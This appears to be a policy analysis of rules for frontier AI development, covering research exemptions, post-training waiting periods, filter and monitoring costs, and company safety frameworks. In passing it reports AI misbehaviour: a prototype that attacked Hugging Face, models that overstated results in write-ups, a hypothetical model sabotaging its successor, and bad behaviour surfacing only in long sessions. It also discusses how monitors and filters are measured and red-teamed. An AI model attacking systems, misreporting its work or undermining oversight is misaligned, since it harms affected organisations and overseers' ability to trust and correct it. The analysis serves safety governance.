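A permit can describe an ExploitGym run precisely, but "safety research" is much vaguer. A company that wanted to use a model without safeguards for ordinary development would have an incentive to call that work safety research. Kwon and Casper find that AI regulation doesn't clearly separate exempt research from operational use, even though the EU AI Act's main exception is fairly narrow. The distinction is especially hard to draw at an AI company, because research is a large part of its operations.

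Even when researchers are honest, a regulator won't learn much by asking whether an experiment is "really" about safety, because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should make the model less likely to break into someone's servers, but also more useful in the workplace, where assignments are often unclear or impossible.

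The ambiguity extends to tests. A hacking evaluation produces a score that the developer needs for its safety framework, but it also produces thousands of graded attempts that the developer could use to train a model to hack better.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to judge such work by whether the company publishes it. The proposal is part of a plan to make companies use a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 25 percent, for safety research. Regulators would struggle to verify the purpose of the research, because companies know far more about it and most of it probably mixes safety with capabilities. Companies would instead publish the results and code by default, with exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records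 and make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

The same condition could apply to an exemption from release safeguards, where it would give companies less reason to label capability research as safety research. Suppose an experiment costs $2 million and produces a training method worth $10 million to a company if its competitors don't have it. If the company keeps the method secret, it comes out $8 million ahead. If it has to publish at once, its competitors get the method too, and it loses most of the advantage it spent $2 million to gain.

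The deadline matters almost as much as the duty to publish. If the company can wait six months, it may train its next model with the new method before anyone else has read about it.

AI Futures Project acknowledges the main objection, which is that a company may keep its best code and algorithms out of an experiment if everything in it has to become public. Its researchers would then study an older or simplified system, and their findings might not apply to the company's frontier model. This objection is even more serious for an exemption than for a computing quota, because the case for letting safety researchers use an unprotected frontier model is that some questions can't be answered without one. A publication requirement might push that work back to weaker models.

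Redactions help, but each one restores some of the secrecy that makes hidden capability research profitable. AI Futures Project is unsure how much redaction to allow, but suggests starting with a quota of around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raising it if the arrangement works. An exemption from safeguards could also start small, with a limited amount of computing for unprotected models.

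It also describes an alternative in which the research stays private. Auditors would check that the work was for safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. Researchers could then study the real production system. But auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary, and predict the value of a result that nobody has used yet. In a separate proposal to limit which models may assist AI research, AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game.

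Some exempted work is poorly suited to publication in any case. A developer shouldn't publish a helpful-only model's best answers about biological weapons, or a working attack on a filter that is still in use. Transcripts of accidents can also be sensitive. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript from the three incidents it disclosed in July and held back the others to protect the organisations involved. For dangerous-capability tests, publishing the scores and showing the details to auditors would make more sense.

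A limit on reuse would address part of the remaining problem. The developer could run the test but could not train other models on the attempts it produced or use the unprotected model as their teacher. A model that never leaves the company can still shape its successors, and OpenAI's plans after the incident include alignment tests for unreleased models that serve as teachers. Auditors could check compliance against training data records, which is easier than establishing what a researcher intended.

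A complete ban on reuse would be too strict, because the best response to a newly discovered flaw is often to train the next model on examples of it. The developer could be allowed to do this if it published the method, with hazardous details removed. Neither the limit on reuse nor the publication requirement would stop a researcher from taking useful knowledge from an exempted experiment to another team.

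## Waiting periods counted from the end of training

A rule can also impose a waiting period, which bars a company from using a new model for stated purposes until a fixed number of days after it finishes training. In every current proposal, those purposes include AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

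A waiting period can give people time to examine a new model before it shapes its successor, and can slow the cycle in which each model helps develop the next. It does nothing to prevent theft of the weights, and it may leave an employee free to misuse the model for something other than research.

### What each proposal forbids

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei calls the step an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits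 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During that time, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

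Amodei argues for a waiting period because self-improvement comes in degrees. For years, AI companies have used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A law against all of this would ban a lot of mundane engineering, while a law against only the extreme case would depend on someone recognising it in time. A waiting period mostly avoids this problem because it bars only the newest models from doing any of this work.

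AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait in August 2026. Companies could use models to help with AI research only if those models had finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This was one of four options for slowing down frontier development, and the group had not settled on the number.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stricter variant that would bar all internal use except safety testing during the waiting period. The period would start when the developer filed a checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint of its weights) with an auditor. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint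 early, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained a version that could counter it.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project | annawang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | About nine months | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Forbidden | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Use to enhance future frontier models' capabilities | Conducting or assisting AI research and development | All internal use except safety testing |
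| Models | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Any AI that finished training too recently | Checkpoints in a family substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait |
| Still allowed | Safety and security work, and use outside capability research | Use that doesn't enhance future frontier models | Public release; ideally also testing, safety research and monitoring | Safety testing and further training of the checkpoint itself |

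The choice of verb affects what a rule permits. Suppose an engineer uses a new model in its first week to repair the software that feeds text into training runs. The repair is hardly "research aimed at" better models, so Anthropic's wording probably permits it. But it does assist AI development, so the nine-month rule would forbid it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead classifies work by its effects. It would count any work that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety, and it lists data filtering as a central case. It acknowledges that the category has no crisp definition and many edge cases.

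"Advances the frontier" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to Anthropic's own best model or to the best model anywhere. On the second reading, a company that had fallen behind a rival could start using each new model immediately, because none would advance the frontier.

Companies have started to discuss how to measure the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a freshly pretrained model predicts text. OpenAI had published its own figures a month earlier. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would be a poor sole test of which models have to wait. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it to set limits.

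### What one wait costs

Suppose a company's research runs $s$ times as fast with a new model as with the best model it may already use. If it has to wait $d$ days for the new one, it spends those days working at the old speed. With the new model, it could have done the same work in $d/s$ days. The wait has therefore cost it

$$d - \frac{d}{s} = d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress.

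| Wait | Cost if $s = 1.2$ | Cost if $s = 2$ | Cost if $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days | 12.6 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 75 days | 12.5 days | 37.5 days | 67.5 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 81 days |

A single wait sets researchers back by at most its own length, and by far less if the old model is nearly as good as the new one. The table fits a nine-month wait less well, because Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks apart. At that pace, a nine-month rule would leave researchers several models behind, and $s$ would have to measure the whole gap between their model and the newest one.

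The value of $s$ measures how much a new model speeds up research compared with the one before it. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure seems to describe AI help as a whole, so 2 is probably too large a value for $s$. If four successive models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have sped up research by a factor of $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$. A 14-day wait would then delay research by a little over two days.

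The actual loss to research could be even smaller. The formula assumes that researchers would use the new model fully from the first day, but they need time to learn what it is good at. They can also postpone the tasks that would benefit most from the new model until day 15. And in some research, most of the time goes to waiting for experiments to run, which a better model can't speed up much.

An attractive feature of the formula is that the wait delays progress more when the situation is more dangerous. If AI barely speeds up research, $s$ is close to 1 and the wait causes almost no delay. If each model makes research several times faster, the wait delays progress by nearly its full length. AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should have little reason to oppose the policy, because on their view it hardly slows anyone down.

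### How waits add up

A delay to one model also delays everything built with it. In a hypothetical example, a company has just finished Model 1. Each later model would take 120 days to build at the company's speed before Model 1, and each new model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The table shows the day the company finishes each model.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
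| Model 2 | Day 80 | Day 85 | Day 105 |
| Model 3 | Day 133 | Day 143 | Day 183 |
| Model 4 | Day 169 | Day 183 | Day 237 |
| Model 5 | Day 193 | Day 211 | Day 279 |
| Model 6 | Day 208 | Day 232 | Day 314 |

Each 14-day wait adds about 4.7 days to the schedule, as the formula predicts, and by Model 6 the five waits have added a little over three weeks. A 4.7-day delay is a small share of the time it takes to build Model 2 but a large share for Model 6, which would take only 16 days without a wait.

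The 75-day wait adds 25 days of delay per model at first. After that the formula for a single wait no longer applies, because the company finishes Model 4 before Model 3's waiting period ends and so has to build Model 4 entirely with Model 2. By Model 6 the company is more than 100 days late, well over the length of any single wait.

Without a wait, each model in this example takes a third less time than the one before, so the company finishes infinitely many models before day 240. Real research would hit other limits first, such as computing power, but even a short wait rules out this absurd result. In any 14-day stretch, researchers can use only models that the company finished before the stretch began, which limits how fast they can work. That limit rises from one stretch to the next and can get very high. This is one reasonable reading of Amodei's description of the waiting period as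 "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

The example also shows what happens if a company continually updates its model, which could otherwise keep restarting the waiting period. Under a rule like annawang's, each checkpoint has its own waiting period, so a developer that filed a new checkpoint every week and had to wait 14 days would always have a two-week-old version to work with. The wait would never shut its researchers out completely, but it also wouldn't slow them down much, since two weeks of training rarely make a huge difference.

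For the same reason, annawang would let the developer keep training a checkpoint during its wait. If the wait blocked training too, developers would want to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep inventing better methods that they could not yet apply, and progress might jump when training resumed.

### What the forecasting model predicts

The AI Futures Project has a more elaborate model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. Lifland used it to estimate how long the waits would delay two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait kept up throughout this period delays the two milestones by about two weeks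 and four weeks, respectively.

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait through a series of small improvements. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, as annawang would.

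Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They ran AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. But the two sets of figures fit the idea that waits add up. With a 14-day wait, the delay grows from about 14 days when AI research becomes fully automated to about 28 when AI can do nearly all white-collar work and 37 at superintelligence.

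Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They compare their result of four months with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that slowing down might give a much longer delay of "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive.

Other methods might get closer. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that companies could delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year if they used no more than 15 percent of their computing power for capability research from January 2027. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though without much confidence. Leaving politics aside, the post favours using both,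 because a cap slows research immediately, while more of a waiting period's benefits come later.

### The argument over fourteen days

Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if no progress happened during the waits, Anthropic would gain $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, in which case the gain would be smaller.

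His calculation is also generous to Anthropic in assuming no progress during the waits, which amounts to making $s$ infinite. With $s = 2$, the same six waits would gain 42 days, and with $s = 1.2$ only 14. So supporters and critics largely agree on the size of the effect, which is roughly two weeks to three months.

Häggström and Amodei disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that, and ideally should abandon the project. Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic isn't on such a course. He believes AI can be built safely and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe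 otherwise.

If Häggström is right about the danger, a 14-day wait hardly seems adequate. But even someone much less pessimistic could find his argument against making the wait conditional on rivals persuasive. At $s = 1.2$, a 60-day wait sets a company back by ten days of progress per model. A company that takes the risk seriously could probably accept that for at least one model, whatever its rivals do.

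The better argument for the 14-day wait is that it gives companies and governments practice at slowing down. Lifland values it partly for this reason, although he wants a wait of more than 90 days. In August, AI Futures Project had already argued for trying moderate slowdowns immediately, so that companies and governments would learn to carry them out competently and the precedent would make later measures easier. The group also worried that a plan to slow down only after some alarming milestone might never be carried out, because governments might change their minds or people might not agree that the milestone had passed until more dangerous ones had passed too.

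Anthropic has another reason to go first. Amodei has long held that other companies copy good practices they can see, especially once job candidates mention those practices as a reason for choosing Anthropic. A wait that delays each model by two or three days is easy enough for other companies to copy.

Anthropic would learn more from the two-week experiment if it recorded how often researchers asked for exceptions, which tasks were hard to classify, and whether anyone used the new model for capability research by mistake. Without these records, the experiment would delay research slightly and the company would learn very little.

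A fourteen-day wait might also help with safety testing, though how much depends on what staff do during it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed its worst behaviour, which appeared later in long working sessions. Anthropic's version of the wait lets staff use a new model for security work and other tasks outside capability research, so some of that behaviour could emerge before they use the model to develop its successor. Banning all use except safety testing is safer during the wait but would produce less such evidence.

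### When the clock runs out

A fixed waiting period ends on schedule whatever the tests find. Under a 14-day rule with no other conditions, a company that discovers on day 13 that a model tried to sabotage its successor could still use that model for capability research on day 15. A careful company would not do so, but a rule that relies on companies being careful adds little protection.

One remedy is to end the wait only when the developer meets a condition, such as completing an alignment assessment with no serious findings unresolved. In August, AI Futures Project considered limits based on assessed risk better in principle than a fixed wait, since they give companies a reason to withdraw a misaligned model and fix the problem. But companies would put pressure on whoever judged the risk. By the end of November, Lifland was arguing against relying on such safety arguments to set the pace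 for now. Combining a fixed minimum with a condition seems better than using either alone, because the company could not argue its way to a shorter wait, and a bad model would not be cleared automatically when the period ended.

### Public release before internal research

Companies usually use a new model for their own research before releasing it, but a long enough wait would reverse that order. None of these proposals to restrict AI research would by itself stop a company from selling a model during the wait, so the public could have it first. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and counts it as an advantage, because society would have more time to respond.

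Customers get a model before the company's own researchers only if the wait is longer than the time from training to release. Fable 5.1 was at most about three months old when Anthropic published its system card, so under a nine-month rule customers could have used it for about six months before Anthropic's researchers could. Astra was probably no more than a month old at launch, so even with a 60-day wait, customers would have had it about a month before OpenAI could use it to build a successor. With a 14-day wait, neither company would have had to release its model before using it internally. If a company never releases a model, customers don't get it first, however long the wait is.

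If the public got access first, customers and outside researchers would find faults that a company's staff had missed, before the model could pass them on. This order would also weaken the incentive Patel describes for keeping the best models secret, since a secret model could not be used for capability research for nine months anyway.

A company that can't use an expensive model for research may want to start earning money from it quickly. If it releases the model before its misuse filters are ready, a rule meant to reduce one risk could increase the risk of misuse. A long wait therefore works only alongside a firm standard for release. In a case like Anthropic's in November 2026, when the filters were not good enough for general release, the company would have to keep the model from both customers and capability researchers for much of the waiting period.

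The forum post by elifland and romeo also distinguishes waits that bind only a developer's internal use from uniform ones that also cover outside users. Under an internal-only rule, OpenAI could buy access to a new Claude model and use it for AI research while Anthropic's researchers were still waiting. Anthropic could also pay a contractor to generate training data with the model and send it back. AI Futures Project's nine-month wording prohibits both, at least on paper, because it restricts the age of any AI used in AI research, whoever trained it. Enforcing that would require checking what customers do with a public model, which is much more work than checking one company's staff.

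## Costs to research speed, competition and public access

Under a waiting period, staff go without a new model for a while and then use it freely. Release safeguards are less of a burden on any one day, but the burden lasts as long as staff work with them switched on. A filter sometimes blocks harmless requests, and checking what the model writes takes computing power. Agents with narrow permissions leave more work to people, and safety researchers may get the model later. Some of these burdens are now tiny, while others hardly seem to have been measured.

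### Blocked requests

Suppose an engineer sends a model 200 requests a day, a filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of them, and rewording and retrying each blocked request takes 10 minutes. The engineer loses 40 minutes, about 8 percent of an eight-hour day. For a company with 1,000 such engineers, the lost time would equal the work of about 83 full-time engineers.

Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests do much better than this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's consumer website. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05 percent of requests when run in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

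| Share of requests blocked | Blocks per day | Time lost per day | Share of an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 4 | 40 minutes | 8.3% |
| 0.38% (early filter) | 0.76 | 7.6 minutes | 1.6% |
| 0.05% (newer filter) | 0.1 | 1 minute | 0.2% |

The last two rows treat every block as a mistake, so if anything they overstate the burden. But both rates come from public traffic and from filters that screen only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for hacking would block engineers much more often. For engineers who look for security holes in the company's own software, 2 percent may be too low.

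Agents complicate the calculation because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If a filter blocks each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it interrupts a task of $n$ requests is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a block rate of 0.05 percent and 400 requests, that chance is about 18 percent. In practice, blocks depend on the subject, so most tasks would probably run without interruption and a few would be interrupted repeatedly. If an older model handles flagged requests, as in Anthropic's public product, the agent can at least keep working overnight.

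### Extra computing

The early filter also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared several later designs with an older type of system.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
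| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The version with a probe adds less than 1 percent to the model's running costs, if the older system in this comparison added about as much as the one measured in 2025. The probe needs little computation because it reuses the model's own activations. For one mid-sized open model, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), according to the paper, compared with about 8 billion for a pass through a small separate model. Only about 5.5 percent of traffic then goes on to the classifier that needs more computation.

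Since the probe may need refitting for each new model, the developer might have only the two text classifiers on the day training ends. On the same assumption, these would add about 6.6 percent to computing costs. For OpenAI's median researcher, who uses more than $600 of computing a day, the text classifiers would cost roughly $40 a day and the version with a probe about $5. Both amounts are small compared with a researcher's salary. Monitoring everything a coding agent does, and looking for sabotage as well as weapons, would presumably cost more.

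### Permissions and approvals

Even Anthropic did not know in advance how much its prototype of an isolated network would slow its staff down.

The delay from approvals depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour on average, and that arrivals and handling times both vary randomly. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to decision is $1/(12-\lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the average number of requests arriving per hour. At 6 requests an hour, an agent waits an average of 10 minutes for a decision. At 9 the average is 20 minutes, and at 11 it is an hour.

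If a company gives its staff more agents without adding reviewers, review delays could grow quite suddenly from a small nuisance to a serious bottleneck. The company could avoid this by having an automated reviewer handle routine actions while people review rare ones, such as changes to training code. An agent can also work on something else while it waits for review, if the task allows it.

Accidents also slow research. OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models because of an accident in July. A safeguard that slowed all research by 1 percent would delay it by less than four days a year. The safeguard looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because OpenAI's other research continued during the pause and no safeguard prevents every accident.

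### Working without the newest model

Researchers lose more if a safeguard isn't ready and they have to keep using the previous model. The extra loss depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Google has given two different impressions of that.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

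By late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement runs by itself.

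Both could be true, because the October report is about the overall pace of research, while Kavukcuoglu was partly explaining a launch schedule. A company can release several versions of one model generation quickly without its research having sped up much. The incentives also differ, since a safety report looks better if it finds little acceleration, while an interview about new products sounds better if there is a lot. The report at least rests on measurements, but METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help suggests that Google's result may not hold for every company.

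AI could greatly speed up part of research without speeding up the whole by much. If AI makes 40 percent of research work five times as fast and leaves the other 60 percent unchanged, research as a whole goes $1/(0.6+0.4/5) \approx 1.47$ times as fast. If researchers have to use the previous model, which makes the same 40 percent only four times as fast, research goes $1/(0.6+0.4/4) \approx 1.43$ times as fast. They lose about 3 percent of their overall speed, although the older model is 20 percent slower on those tasks.

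*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), one of two tests of models' research ability from October 2026, measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model received a fixed research problem and told a separate coding agent what to run, so its own programming ability did not affect the score. The eight tasks had a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as that baseline (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

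In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

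Models thus seem to be very good at working through a problem that someone has set, and much worse at coming up with a new method. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose researchers have to use the previous model, since they still come up with many of the new methods themselves.

TasteVal also gives a rough idea of how fast an older model falls behind. Among frontier models, efficiency with experiments has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. At that rate, a model two months older is about 37 percent less efficient ($1-2^{-2/3}$), though the uncertainty in the trend gives a range of 24 to 56 percent. But the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent change in the trend, and by that measure the older model would be about 9 percent worse. Choosing experiments is also only one part of research, which requires ideas, data and many chips as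 well.

If a new model speeds up research by a fifth, a month without it delays progress by about five days. That estimate seems reasonable for now, but the delay will grow if AI takes over more of the work.

### Delayed safety research

Safety researkers need new models both as assistants and as subjects of study. Using an older assistant may not hold them back much, at least in choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

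Having only an older model to study is a bigger problem, because it can't show researchers how a new model behaves in long working sessions. The rule's drawbacks therefore depend heavily on its exemption for testing and safety research. If safeguards delayed safety and capability research equally, a company would reach the next model later but understand the current one no better. Giving safety researchers access first would turn the same delay into a head start over capability researchers.

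### Competition

The clearest recent case of a company slowing down alone is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

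Lifland sees less benefit in the delay. AI Futures Project's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research, and the delayed run can presumably use what the researchers learned in the meantime.

Amodei and Lifland are talking about different losses. Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late, and rivals can win customers during that time, while dangerous capabilities arrive less than a week late. That would be a very poor trade if the only aim were to slow those capabilities. But better security and alignment are worth having even if nothing slows down, so safeguards should be judged by how much protection the company gets for the time it loses.

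Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had listed only earlier that month. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, which could easily slow its research more than the delay does.

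Suppose safeguards slow a company's research by 5 percent and its competitors don't adopt them. The company would lose about 18 days of research in a year. It could absorb that loss once, but losing 18 days every year would be uncomfortable when rivals are only a few months apart. Amodei hopes rivals will copy good practices. He also admits a tension in this strategy, because Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

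If the law applies the same safeguards to every frontier developer, most, but not all, of this disadvantage disappears. The leading developer has to build protections against abilities that no model has had before, while companies behind it can copy any methods it publishes. Some costs are also about the same regardless of a company's size, and few developers could move as many engineers to security work as Anthropic did. A law that covers only models near the frontier would at least spare most small companies.

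A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the safeguards cost US companies 18 days a year and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would last about ten years. Good weight security also helps preserve the lead, because a thief who copied the best model could wipe out most of it overnight. With a lead of nine months, or about 270 days, security that cut the yearly chance of such a theft by 7 percentage points would save about 19 days of lead a year on average. In this invented example, that saving alone would offset the 18 days lost to the safeguards.

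The lead is far too short for a more ambitious slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and so probably requires an agreement with China. This is a strong objection to relying on domestic law for a long pause, but a much weaker one to safeguards that delay research by a few weeks a year. Those safeguards would still do nothing about an unprotected model inside a Chinese company.

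### Earlier or later release

An end-of-training rule could make public release earlier or later. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks after training to build its safeguards and then two weeks for commercial preparations.

| | Staff get the model | The public gets it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards due at release | Week 0 | Week 10 | 10 weeks |
| Safeguards due when training ends | Week 8 | Week 10 | 2 weeks |
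| The same, but work on safeguards begins six weeks earlier | Week 2 | Week 4 | 2 weeks |
| Safeguards due when training ends, and eight weeks slower to build | Week 16 | Week 18 | 2 weeks |

The third row is the hopeful case. A company whose own researchers are waiting for the safeguards has a strong reason to start on them early, and once they are built, it has little reason to delay selling the model. In the last row, the safeguards take longer because the people building them can't learn from ordinary use inside the company, which delays access for everyone.

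Anthropic's experience in November shows that slow filters are a realistic worry. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two kinds of "costly delays" separate from the delay to pretraining. Anthropic paused general releases to improve its misuse filters, and it limited staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

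The people who wait for a release include those who would use the model to protect others. Riley (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, that Google gave defenders the model first. This was at least 13 days before the general releases, which Faisal dates from 13 October. A rule that required every release safeguard before any use could remove this head start, so it would need to let trusted defenders use the model with a narrower set of safeguards.

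*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if only a company and a few officials can see what the best models do, society has less time to understand them and react, the company gains power over everyone else, and outside researchers have only weaker models to study. The post argues that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release, and it tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

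That conclusion depends on the post's judgement that catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models is quite low. For more dangerous models, the post suggests that always keeping the public version well behind the one defenders use might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term. But it says this would be expensive, would take discipline, and could leave society badly prepared if the public models ever caught up in one jump. The balance also varies by subject, because biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them without hampering many defenders.

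Rivals can also use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which the post calls plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which might help. The post describes its overall preference for release as tentative.

Its objection is to delaying release while development and internal use continue. An end-of-training rule that applied every release safeguard to staff would largely avoid this objection, because staff and public would wait together. The staged version, in which staff start using the model before the misuse filters are finished, slows research much less but leaves most of the gap between staff and public access. A developer could narrow that gap by not using the model for capability research until the filters are ready for the public. Its researchers would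 then have to work with the older model for longer, losing perhaps five days of progress for each month they wait.

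## When company safety frameworks require safeguards

No major developer's safety framework seems to use the end of training as its trigger for safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests as a standard part of such frameworks, and gives tests before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. But tests only measure the danger. The deadline for safeguards matters more than the test date, because a company can test a model in March and still have until June to protect it.

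### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment if a model reaches the High level, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. In a 2025 survey answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said the development requirement also covers models it forecasts will reach Critical, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed".

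OpenAI's framework is stricter than the end-of-training rule at Critical, where safeguards start before training ends, but much looser at High. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so the prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July did not have that rating. The framework's development requirement therefore did not cover the prototype, and the release requirement would never have applied to it.

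The Critical level affected Astra even while it was only suspected. Besides the tighter controls of early August, many research workloads stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI did not restart one large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, after it had set new safety and security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after first suspecting it. A trigger that required a confirmed rating would not have applied during those weeks.

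In its survey answer, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document in mid-August, and that most of it dated to 2023. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the difference between High and Critical probably still applies.

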